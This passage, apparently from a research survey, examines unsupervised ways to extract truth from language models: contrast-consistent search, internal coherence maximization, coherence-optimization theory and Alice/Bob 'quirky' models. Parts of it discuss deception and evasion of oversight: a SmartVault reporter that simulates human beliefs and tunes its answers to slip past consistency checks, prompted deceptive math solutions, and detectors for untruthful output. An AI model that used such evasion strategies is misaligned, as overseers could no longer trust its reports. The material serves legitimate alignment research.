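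Claims trained into a model can also pass a test of consistency under negation. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained versions of a model to accept one of four descriptions of the world and reject the other three. They projected each version's activations onto a truth direction fitted to the original model. In all 12 cases they could test, negation moved the claims a version had learned to accept towards false and the claims it had learned to reject towards true. The versions disagree with one another, so they cannot all be right. As with the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted, consistency under negation is evidence that a model has accepted a claim, not that the claim is true.

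### Coherence as one condition among four

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal representation deserves to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it follows the rules of logic and probability, applies to combinations of statements, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
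- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work that probes for truth fail when they rely on only one condition. They tested probes that another team had trained on correct labels, with no negated statements in the data. When they added negations, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. They also found contrast-consistent search fragile when they reworded statements using negations. They blame the number of other coherent structures, such as "believed by most Westerners" and "true in some other possible world".

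Majority belief can fail the test for "and", as in the discursive dilemma. But truth in another possible world satisfies every rule of logic, because a possible world is a complete and consistent description of how things could be. Logical constraints alone therefore cannot identify the actual world.

Requiring a single direction to work across tasks might rule out some of the remaining candidates, but it might also rule out truth. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others, and one trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly point in different directions and carry over only when their directions are similar. Requiring a single direction could then exclude some of what a model knows. Ravfogel and colleagues showed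 how next-word training can produce a truth direction, but their corpus contained only one simple kind of fact.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. Burns and colleagues only read activations, so their results do not show whether the models used that information. Even a probe that passes this test could be detecting a character's opinion rather than the truth, because a model might well use that opinion to continue a text about the character.

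Accuracy is the only one of the four conditions that compares the representation with the world, and testing it requires questions with known answers. The choice of questions matters. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe fitted only to cases where a model gives the answer it was told to give cannot distinguish that answer from the truth. One labelled question is enough to tell a truth probe from its reverse, but researchers need labelled questions that Alice gets wrong to tell it from a probe that reads Alice's opinion.

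## Labels chosen for how well they predict one another

Contrast-consistent search compares a statement only with its own negation, while internal coherence maximization compares each answer with the answers to all the other questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed this second method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to label a set of claims as true or false without an answer key. The method uses a base model's predictions and a few simple rules about which labels contradict each other. Developers can then fine-tune the model on those labels.

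### The score

The researchers put many claims into one prompt, each followed by the label "True" or "False". They hide one label and read off the probability the model gives it when all the other labels are visible. They do this for every label and add up the logarithms:

mutual predictability = log P(label 1 | all other labels) + log P(label 2 | all other labels) + ...

If the labels follow a concept that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, each one should be easy to predict from the rest. But a base model also continues simple patterns. When every other claim in the prompt has the label "True", the model will be nearly certain that the last one does too, whatever it says. Mutual predictability alone therefore rewards giving every claim the same label, so Wen and colleagues subtract a penalty:

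score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The number α sets the balance between the two terms. The rules for contradictions are basic. For example, two solutions to a math problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, and A cannot be better than B if B is better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
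2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on the automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. The table uses made-up probabilities, natural logarithms and an α of 1:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
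|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |

The first set is the most predictable but loses because it contains contradictions. The third is the exact reverse of the winning set and just as consistent, and it loses only because the model already associates harmlessness with honesty. Contrast-consistent search cannot distinguish a set of answers from its reverse, but here the model can, because it has learned what words like "harmless" and "True" mean.

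### The search

Even 100 claims have 2^100 possible sets of labels, too many to score. Wen and colleagues therefore use a search based on simulated annealing. Early on, the search sometimes accepts a worse set of labels to avoid getting stuck, and it does so less often as a number called the temperature falls.

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably an unlabelled one that is logically related to a labelled one. The search can also return to claims it has already labelled.
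3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in view of the other labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and choose the pair with the best score.
5. Keep the changes if the score has risen. If it has fallen by d, keep them with probability exp(−d/T), where T is the temperature.

At step n the temperature is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), so it starts at 10 and takes about 10,000 steps to reach 1. If a change lowers the score by 2 points, the search keeps it 82% of the time at a temperature of 10 and 14% at a temperature of 1.

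Suppose the search starts by randomly labelling claim 1 "true". It picks claim 2 next because the two claims are related. The only example in the prompt has the label "true", so the model gives "true" the higher probability for claim 2 as well, but labelling both claims "true" is a contradiction. The repair step compares "true, false" with "false, true". If the model gives each label a probability of 0.5 in the first pair and 0.8 in the second, the scores are −1.39 and −0.45. The search keeps the second pair, which corrects the random mistake about claim 1.

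With these two examples in the prompt, the model labels claim 3 false. If each of the three labels now has a probability of 0.85, the score is −0.49. This is 0.04 lower than before because the sum has one more negative term, but the search will almost certainly accept such a small drop. Claim 4 then gets the label "true", and the score rises to −0.42.

The search starts with random labels for a few claims, which give the model examples of the task. Without examples, the model's labels are close to random. If every claim starts with a random label, though, the search often gets stuck with a poor set of labels. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on TruthfulQA, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

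In the real experiments α usually starts at 50, so a contradiction lowers the score less than even a small loss of predictability does. This may be why maximising the score still left many contradictions, and why the researchers added the repair step. Removing the consistency rules altogether made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. But on Alpaca, a dataset of pairs of chatbot responses, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

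### Results against golden labels and human judges

Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On GSM8K the task was to judge whether a proposed solution was correct, on TruthfulQA whether a proposed answer was true, and on Alpaca which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. A fourth task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives the models' accuracy on new examples after they had learned from each kind of label, with contrast-consistent search for comparison:

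| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Dataset's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the method did almost as well as golden labels. On Alpaca, where the test labels were the majority view of four people, it did better than the dataset's own labels, which each came from one person. On the blog posts, five human judges were right only 60% of the time, so the method extracted an ability that human labels could not have taught.

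The search made systematic mistakes. When the researchers made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had its errors placed at random, models trained on it did worse. They suspect that the labels from the search match the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, the wrong labels follow the same understanding as the right ones, and comparing the labels with one another would not reveal the errors.

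Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only the preferred one mentioned it. The prompt asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. The labels could still have been coherent, but they would have reflected some other standard of quality.

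The largest test was to train a chat assistant without human preference labels. Developers normally score an assistant's responses during training with a reward model that has learned from people's choices. Wen and colleagues instead used their method to label 6,000 pairs of responses, trained a first reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs. The resulting assistant, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons with one trained on human labels, according to another reward model. In a later version of the experiment with Claude 4 models, the two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at math and code.

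Human labels still helped where the model's own abilities were weak. When the researchers trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet on about 5,000 pairs, human labels gave better results on average than the method's labels. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult test sets, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's website, that people still have to describe the task, for example by asking which response is more helpful, harmless and honest.

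### Which parts of the method matter

Wen and colleagues thought mutual predictability was the main reason for these results. In January 2026, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones that never directly maximise mutual predictability. They measured how much of the gap between a base model with no examples and a model with golden labels each method closed.

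The simplest technique was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Random labels contain no information about the truth, so the improvement must come from showing the model what the task is. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought accuracy to within a percentage point of the level reached with golden examples. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with golden ones.

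Two additions closed most of the remaining gap. One was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims and those labels become the examples for the next round. The other was enforcing consistency between rounds. If the model's highest-scoring solution to a math problem scored above zero, the researchers marked it and any solutions that gave the same number as true. They marked all other solutions as false. The combination closed 83% to 100% of the gap when the labels served as examples in a prompt, and a version used for fine-tuning closed 91% to 99%.

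Consistency probably helps because it turns a yes-or-no judgement into a comparison. A model biased towards "true" may accept several solutions to the same problem, but it can still give the correct one the highest score. After the researchers made the model's first predictions on GSM8K and Alpaca consistent, fine-tuning on them worked almost as well as fine-tuning on golden labels.

The experiments show that a slow search for the most mutually predictable set of labels is mostly unnecessary on these datasets. Every step of that search has to recalculate the probability of all the labels so far, so the work grows with the square of the number of claims. The search took hours to label 256 claims on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. The experiments do not show that mutual predictability is useless, because in bootstrapping the model chooses each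 label in view of earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predictable from one another anyway.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended with an unnecessary space, after which Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words. In their tests, the base model guessed the author's gender correctly about 75% of the time without any examples, compared with about 65% in the original work. They were not sure why the results differed, but the higher figure means that much of the model's advantage over human judges did not depend on examples.

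### A leak, a ceiling and a failed rerun

The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to popular misconceptions, but it may be too high. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency rule for this dataset relied on the answer key. The rule required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever they shared one in the key.

One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule forces all four to have the same label. A model might label Saint Petersburg correct, but it would almost certainly label London wrong because London hosts a government, and the rule then requires it to label Saint Petersburg wrong too. The rule therefore gives the model some information about the correct labels. Nobody has measured how much this raised the score, and Shrivastava and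 colleagues used the same rule in their tests to keep the comparison fair.

Matching the performance of golden labels also depended on having few of them. The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used up to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by around 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve and some fell to 50–55%. They did not run internal coherence maximization at this scale. Their explanation is that the model learns something new from a large set of correct labels, while its own labels can only bring out what it has already learned.

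They tried to repeat the original experiments on two smaller samples, using the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished with 256 claims. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result on Alpaca, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

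Another group, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), applied the method to moral judgements with four open models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On a sample of questions from one large collection, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the method's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, and more accurate than those from chat versions of the same models. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on everyday moral questions from another collection, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant.

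These results suggest that the collapse on Alpaca is not inevitable, but they are weak evidence about truth. The answer keys record what crowdworkers thought, so a high score means the method recovered a common opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct.

Shrivastava and colleagues point out that all of these datasets are also fairly easy cases, because no other feature in them is more salient than the right answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that bootstrapping and several related methods did worse when another feature was more salient.

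### The most probable set of answers

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 | answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + ...

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together, so a clearer name for it is joint log-probability. It measures more than how well the answers fit together, since a set of unrelated answers also scores highly if the model gives each one a probability near 1.

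The most probable set of answers need not contain the most probable individual answers. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put mustard or another sauce on burgers and ketchup or another sauce on fries, split evenly among the four combinations. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), but mayonnaise on both is the most common combination because each of the others has only 17.5%. In the same way, a minority with a shared view can score higher than a majority with scattered views, whether or not the shared view is true.

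Maximising the joint log-probability is the same as looking for the set of answers with the shortest description, because an efficient code that uses the model's predictions needs about −log₂ P bits for a set with probability P. That is 1.7 bits for mayonnaise on both and 2.5 for mustard and ketchup. Krestnikov's compression explanation used a similar idea.

Qiu and colleagues prove that debate between two copies of a model is an exact case of their procedure. Internal coherence maximization only approximates it, because it predicts each answer from all the others, not just from the earlier ones. That difference can matter when a model considers only two sets of ten answers possible: the true set, with probability 0.9, and its exact opposite, with probability 0.1. The true set takes 0.15 bits to describe and the opposite set takes 3.3, so the joint log-probability favours the truth. But nine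 answers from either set are enough to predict the tenth with certainty, so both sets have perfect mutual predictability, which doesn't account for how improbable the false set was to begin with. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores nearly agree when there are many answers and each adds little to the predictions, but a small difference can still determine which of two perfectly coherent sets scores higher.

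### What the theory proves

The main results concern a learner that has some correct labels. It has the right answers to N questions chosen at random from a larger set. It picks the set of answers that does best on those N questions after a penalty for long descriptions. Let L be the number of bits the model needs to describe the correct answers to the whole set of questions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

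accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With 1,000 correct labels and δ = 0.05, this guarantees an accuracy of 77% if L is 10 bits and 54% if L is 50 bits. At 250 bits it guarantees nothing. A model that gives both answers equal probability would need one bit for every yes-or-no question.

A second theorem shows that a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. The theorem applies only to rare, very bad outcomes. Qiu and colleagues stress that a better guarantee for the worst case does not make a method better in typical cases, and they did not compare their method with other ways of penalising complicated answers. Both theorems assume that the order of the questions does not affect the joint probability, which is only roughly true of language models.

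The guarantee disappears when there are no correct labels, because N is then zero. Internal coherence maximization was designed for this situation. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the model's earlier training takes the place of the missing labels, so that maximising the joint log-probability alone is equivalent to using labels and a penalty, provided the number of unlabelled questions is right. They support the conjecture with a heuristic argument.

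Another gap separates the theorem from a real base model. Qiu and colleagues recommend pretrained models because these have learned from the largest available sample of the relevant process. But next-word training brings a model closer to the process that generates text, which differs from the process that generates correct answers wherever many writers are wrong.

The method seems able to settle on a coherent conspiracy theory even under the condition that Qiu and colleagues consider sufficient. They say that what the model has learned makes most such theories improbable, and that the truth only has to be easier to describe than an average set of answers drawn from the model. But suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to one false set of answers, 0.2 to the true set, and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over 1,024 others. The true set takes 2.3 bits to describe and the average is 4.5,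 so the condition holds. The false set takes only 1 bit, however, so a method that looks for the most probable set will choose it.

### Tests of the theory

Finding the most probable set of answers directly is impractical, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws some answers based on the others. They tested a version of it on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which wrote its own answers to 100 problems over 40 rounds. Average accuracy across 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 problems not used in the sampling, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

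Accuracy was often higher partway through. The best round of each run came about halfway and averaged 45.9%, but this figure averages only the highest of many noisy measurements from each run, and choosing the best round requires the answer key. The model's developers had also already trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model. They report 44.4% for it on GSM8K with a different prompt, so the sampling may mostly have recovered an ability that a better prompt would have shown.

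In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested whether fit among answers can expose deception. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult math problems, as well as deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. They grouped the problems into sets of about five on related topics and used a much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to score the solutions in two ways. The deceptive solutions scored higher when the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the separate solutions, but the honest ones scored higher when they subtracted that sum from the joint log-probability.

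The second quantity is the logarithm of the Shogenji measure, with the probability of the text in place of the probability that the claims are true. It therefore measures only how well the texts fit together, and it separated honest from deceptive solutions that the weak model probably could not have checked. But something other than truth could explain this result, since correct solutions to related problems may use the same methods and phrases, which would make them easier to predict from one another.

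Qiu and colleagues go much further and say that being plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. But Krestnikov's results with a consistent false rule suggest that a liar who used the same false method throughout might pass the test. Qiu and colleagues caution that they obtained their deceptive solutions by prompting, and that the signal may not appear in deception that arises in other ways.

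They also tested which kind of model produces joint log-probabilities that best track answer quality. They used models to score answers from eight chatbots, then compared the scores with the chatbots' ratings on a public website where people vote for the better response. As the scoring models got larger, agreement between the scores and the ratings improved most for base models and least for models trained to be helpful and safe. But the ratings measure people's preferences, and people don't always prefer the true answer.

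### Too much coherence

Pushing the joint log-probability too high can make answers worse. In early runs on GSM8K, the sampling sometimes converged on a narrow set of answers that were probable together but often wrong. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt, without the answers from previous rounds. In other experiments, many rounds of sampling made the text unnatural, and in one of them answers to science questions took on the emotional style of the answers to personal questions.

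Qiu and colleagues describe two causes. The model's probabilities may differ slightly from what the developers want, and strong optimisation can make that difference large. There may also be too many unlabelled questions in an area where the model's earlier training taught it little. The answers then support one another, with almost no outside information to correct them. This might explain why accuracy on Alpaca fell from 75% to 46%, although nobody has tested it.

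The proposed remedies are to stop sooner, use fewer questions or keep more randomness in the sampling. To decide how far to take any of these, developers have to measure accuracy or some other quality they care about. A small set of questions with known answers would be enough, but the method would then no longer be fully unsupervised.

### Where the information about truth comes from

The search for coherent labels cannot add information about the world, because its only inputs are the model, the questions, the instructions and consistency rules that people supply, and some random numbers. It can still make the answers more accurate, as people can correct their own arithmetic when they notice that two results conflict.

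People supply some of the information. They tell the model which concept to look for, and for TruthfulQA their consistency rule revealed part of the answer key. The rest comes from the training corpus. A base model can label solutions to math problems because it has learned some mathematics from people who mostly got it right. It can label many popular misconceptions because they are well known as misconceptions and other writers have corrected them.

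A thousand labels from one model therefore lack the independence that even Bovens and Hartmann's theorem assumes witnesses have. If the model has learned to associate the word "true" with what careful medical writers say, the other labels in a set of health claims will help it reject the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. But if careful writers share a misconception, the same labels will make the model more confident in that misconception.

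## When another belief system fits together as well as the truth

A misconception that careful writers share is hard to remove because related beliefs support it. A model trained on human text learns many systems of mutually supporting beliefs, such as those of most people, each political party and the followers of a conspiracy theory. The isolation objection is a practical problem for language models because real people hold these rival systems and training rewards the model for reproducing them.

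### The guarded vault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond, to explain the problem. An AI system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake that looks fine on camera. To predict that footage correctly, the AI system probably had to infer that the fake would be there, so it would have information that people need but cannot see.

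Developers could try to extract this information by training a reporter, an extra part of the model that reads its internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds whatever in the model's internal state corresponds to the diamond's location and reports that. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and reports that. They give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened. If the fake is good enough to fool everyone, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

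Errors in the training labels favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 situations and get 20 wrong, a simulator that reproduces their mistakes matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 980.

More informative labels help, but not enough. Someone who plans a trick can correctly label footage that would fool an onlooker, and AI assistants can teach people more about how the vault works. But a reporter trained on these labels could simulate a better-informed person, and it would then still miss any tampering that relied on something the model had learned and people had not.

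A language model can learn the human simulator even more easily, because it already has a detailed model of what people believe. For the question about cracking your knuckles, predicting what most people would say may be at least as easy as working out what is true.

### Penalties that might favour the translator

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so developers need something else to make training produce the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider several regularisers, which are penalties added to the training loss to favour one kind of solution. They look for a counterexample to each, and reject any that would fail for even one plausible kind of model.

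| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator only has to locate human concepts in the model, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the model is very large and unlike human thought, translating it may be more complex than human reasoning |
| Computation | The translator can look up what the model has already worked out | Searching a huge model may take longer than simulating a person |
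| Using results that the model computes late, such as the final footage | The model works out the theft before it works out the footage | It may be clear that people will think the diamond is safe before it is clear whether it is |
| Working with many different models | A translation fits one model's internal details, while the simulator needs only the footage | The simulator can check which model it is attached to and give nonsense answers for any other |

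In the counterexample to the third penalty, a very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft has not happened yet. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to reply "yes" as soon as the diamond is certain either to be safe or to look safe.

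None of these counterexamples shows that the penalty would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation than complexity, because a carefully chosen set of training questions might require so much computation from the simulator that the penalty would favour the translator.

### Why the simulator can pass consistency checks

Another proposal is to penalise reporters whose answers are inconsistent. In any single situation, this penalty doesn't affect the human simulator, because it gives the answers a person would find most convincing. But people can also compare its answers across situations.

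Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and, independently, a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some sequences of actions include a step, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, that people notice but think makes no difference. The model has learned that this step raises the chance of tampering to 49%.

After this step, the diamond appears safe about half the time. A person who sees it there thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, and that either alone would explain the footage. The human simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance of a successful defence, but a chance of well under 1% that both happened, compared with about 6% if the events were independent. The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of a successful defence, and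 treats the two as independent. The strong negative correlation in the simulator's reports is a sign that it is reasoning backwards from the footage.

A more elaborate simulator could remove this sign. It would start with the answers a person would give, search for correlations that a checker might find suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove those correlations without changing what the answers imply about the footage. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone could establish the truth. In practice, people choose between consistent stories partly by preferring simple explanations of a kind that has worked before.

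Cheating also has to take less computation than translating, or a penalty on computation would rule it out. The computation it needs depends mostly on the size of the human's picture of the world, not on the size of the model. The simulator does need information about where human beliefs go wrong, but it could get this from an intermediate picture only twice as large as the human's, even if the full model were a trillion times larger.

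Christiano and colleagues say this argument is very far from watertight, and that some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage. Their examples are worst-case thought experiments. They show that a reporter could pass every check a human can apply while reporting only human beliefs, but they don't show how often training would produce such a reporter.

### Could the candidates fit on a short list?

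Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, expects this to be less of a problem in real models. He accepts that a probe might find what a human would say instead of what the model has worked out. But he thinks a model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. Computing whether a statement is true, or whether people believe it, may often be useful to a model, but computing whether Bill Gates believes it is rarely useful unless the prompt mentions him.

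If so, researchers could search for one such feature, then for another that differs from it, and so on until they had a complete list. Choosing from a list of eight takes three bits of information, and choosing from a list of 1,024 takes ten. That is far less than the 100 bits needed to choose among the 2^100 sets of answers that a probe could give to 100 questions with zero loss.

Burns suggests that we could do some of the choosing without labels. Suppose a model knows far more than any person, and only two features remain on the list, one for human opinion and one for the model's own belief. On questions too hard for people, the first should be close to 0.5, because people would not know the answer, while the second should be close to 0 or 1.

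This test may work for questions beyond human knowledge, but it would not help with popular misconceptions, because people are often confident about them. Someone who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would say that it does, not "I don't know". Ideologies and conspiracy theories also give firm answers to questions that nobody can settle.

The list may also be much longer than Burns expects. Suppose a model has separate features for ten groups of facts, such as facts about vaccines or the climate. A probe could combine them by reading some groups correctly and swapping true and false in the others, and its answers would still be consistent under negation. Ten groups allow 1,024 combinations, and 100 groups allow more than 10^30. Checks that connect claims from different groups would remove many of these, but probably not the combinations that real people believe.

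### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Researchers can test whether truth can be separated from a rival set of answers by building a model that has learned both. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets. Each of the resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob".

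Bob's errors follow rules. He accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, and he says a city is its region's capital if it is the region's largest city. These rules make his answers a rival belief system rather than a set of random mistakes.

The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A probe trained to read Bob's answers scored 0.53 on this test, and a probe trained to read Alice's answers to hard questions scored 0.87. The table shows how much of the gap between these two scores each method closed:

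| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe trained with correct labels | 75% | not tested |
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component of the differences | 54% | 36% |

The best probe therefore recovered most of the knowledge stored in the model, even though the model was giving Bob's answers and the questions were harder than any used to train the probe. When the questions were no harder than the training questions, the probe closed 89% of the gap.

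The unsupervised methods did much worse when they used all the data. This is a serious drawback because their main attraction is that they can learn from questions nobody can label. They worked best when the researchers first selected easy questions from a context they knew to be truthful, and that selection already uses outside information.

Contrast-consistent search had one advantage over training probes on labels, which was that its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers when the prompt contained his name. Some of the probes trained on labels did switch, especially in the later layers. The unsupervised probes that did better on Alice's questions also did better on Bob's.

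Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had stopped answering truthfully. They recorded how probes in every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged responses that looked unusual by comparison. The best version of this detector scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, though it was trained on no examples from Bob. It detects a change in how a model produces its answers, so a human simulator that worked the same way on easy and hard questions might not trigger it.

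Bob is also easier to distinguish from Alice than the human simulator would be, because he disagrees with her on easy questions as well as hard ones, and the researchers knew that Alice was right. Someone who shared every human misconception would agree with Alice on all the questions that people can label, so probes trained on those questions could track either one's answers.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report latent knowledge, instead of reading it with an external probe. But this persona is also a reporter, so it could learn to report what people would believe rather than what the model knows.

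### Recovering the opinions of parties and countries

Bob's belief system is artificial, but coherence methods can also recover the views of real groups. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used internal coherence maximization to infer different groups' answers to survey questions. They wanted models to represent each group's values without having to ask people for labels.

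Each claim in the prompts has the form "The majority of Republicans would answer this question as", followed by a possible answer. A base model labels these claims true or false. A chat version of the same model then receives the labelled claims as examples and predicts the group's answers to new questions.

They used surveys of Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States and of people in 13 countries. The table shows how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted a group's most common answer:

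| Examples in the prompt | US political groups | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 63.9% |
| Labels from coherence maximization | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| Golden labels from the surveys | 81.0% | 71.2% |

Coherence maximization performed as well as golden labels on both surveys, even though only about 89% of its own labels were correct for Democrats, 90% for Republicans and 76% for Independents. The labeled examples significantly improved predictions for the two parties but not for Independents, who have less of a shared outlook for the method to find.

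To separate coherence from accuracy, the researchers randomly changed some of the inferred labels until the set was as accurate as before but less coherent. The chat model did worse with these labels. Mahbub and colleagues report a difference of roughly eight points on both surveys, but their detailed results for the countries show 67.0%, a difference of just under five points.

A likely explanation is that the model can more easily infer whose views to continue when the labels are coherent. If the mistakes in a set of Republican opinions are still things that a typical Republican might say, the outlook is easier to recognise than if the mistakes are random. A coherent set of falsehoods would have the same advantage, since the model could also recognise the outlook behind examples that all come from one conspiracy theory.

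The labels for Democrats and Republicans do not contradict each other, because each label is a claim about what a particular group would answer. But the answers themselves often conflict, and the procedure recovers either set depending on which group the prompt names. The coherence score measures how well the labels fit together once someone has chosen the group. If a developer asks only whether an answer is true, the model has to supply the point of view, and it might base its labels on the truth as it has learned it, the majority opinion or the views of one party.

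The results for some countries also show that more coherent labels can be less accurate. For the three countries where the method did worst (Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain), the researchers replaced four of the model's least certain labels per country with the real survey answers, then reran the search with those labels fixed. The coherence score fell, but accuracy on new questions rose, by more than 30 points for Nigeria. Choosing the questions at random worked much less well, giving 42% accuracy for Nigeria compared with 70%.

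These gains may be partly luck, since the researchers picked the three countries because their first results were poor. But it makes sense that the results improved. The model had little text by Nigerians to learn from, so it had probably filled the gaps with a coherent but partly wrong picture, and a few facts from outside corrected it.

### When truth is not the most salient feature

Mahbub and colleagues told the model whose views they wanted. Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt asks for the truth but some other feature is more salient. They compared bootstrapping, contrast-consistent search, the simpler principal-component method and several others. They did not run internal coherence maximization, but bootstrapping gives similar results and takes less compute.

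In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem from GSM8K. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points when the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense.

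Canavan and colleagues think the professor's view did the most damage because it was the most salient to the model. The professor resembles Alice in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, but the problems here have definite mathematical answers. The professor's view also harmed prompt-only methods as well as probes. Normalising within clusters, which had helped with Alice, made no appreciable difference.

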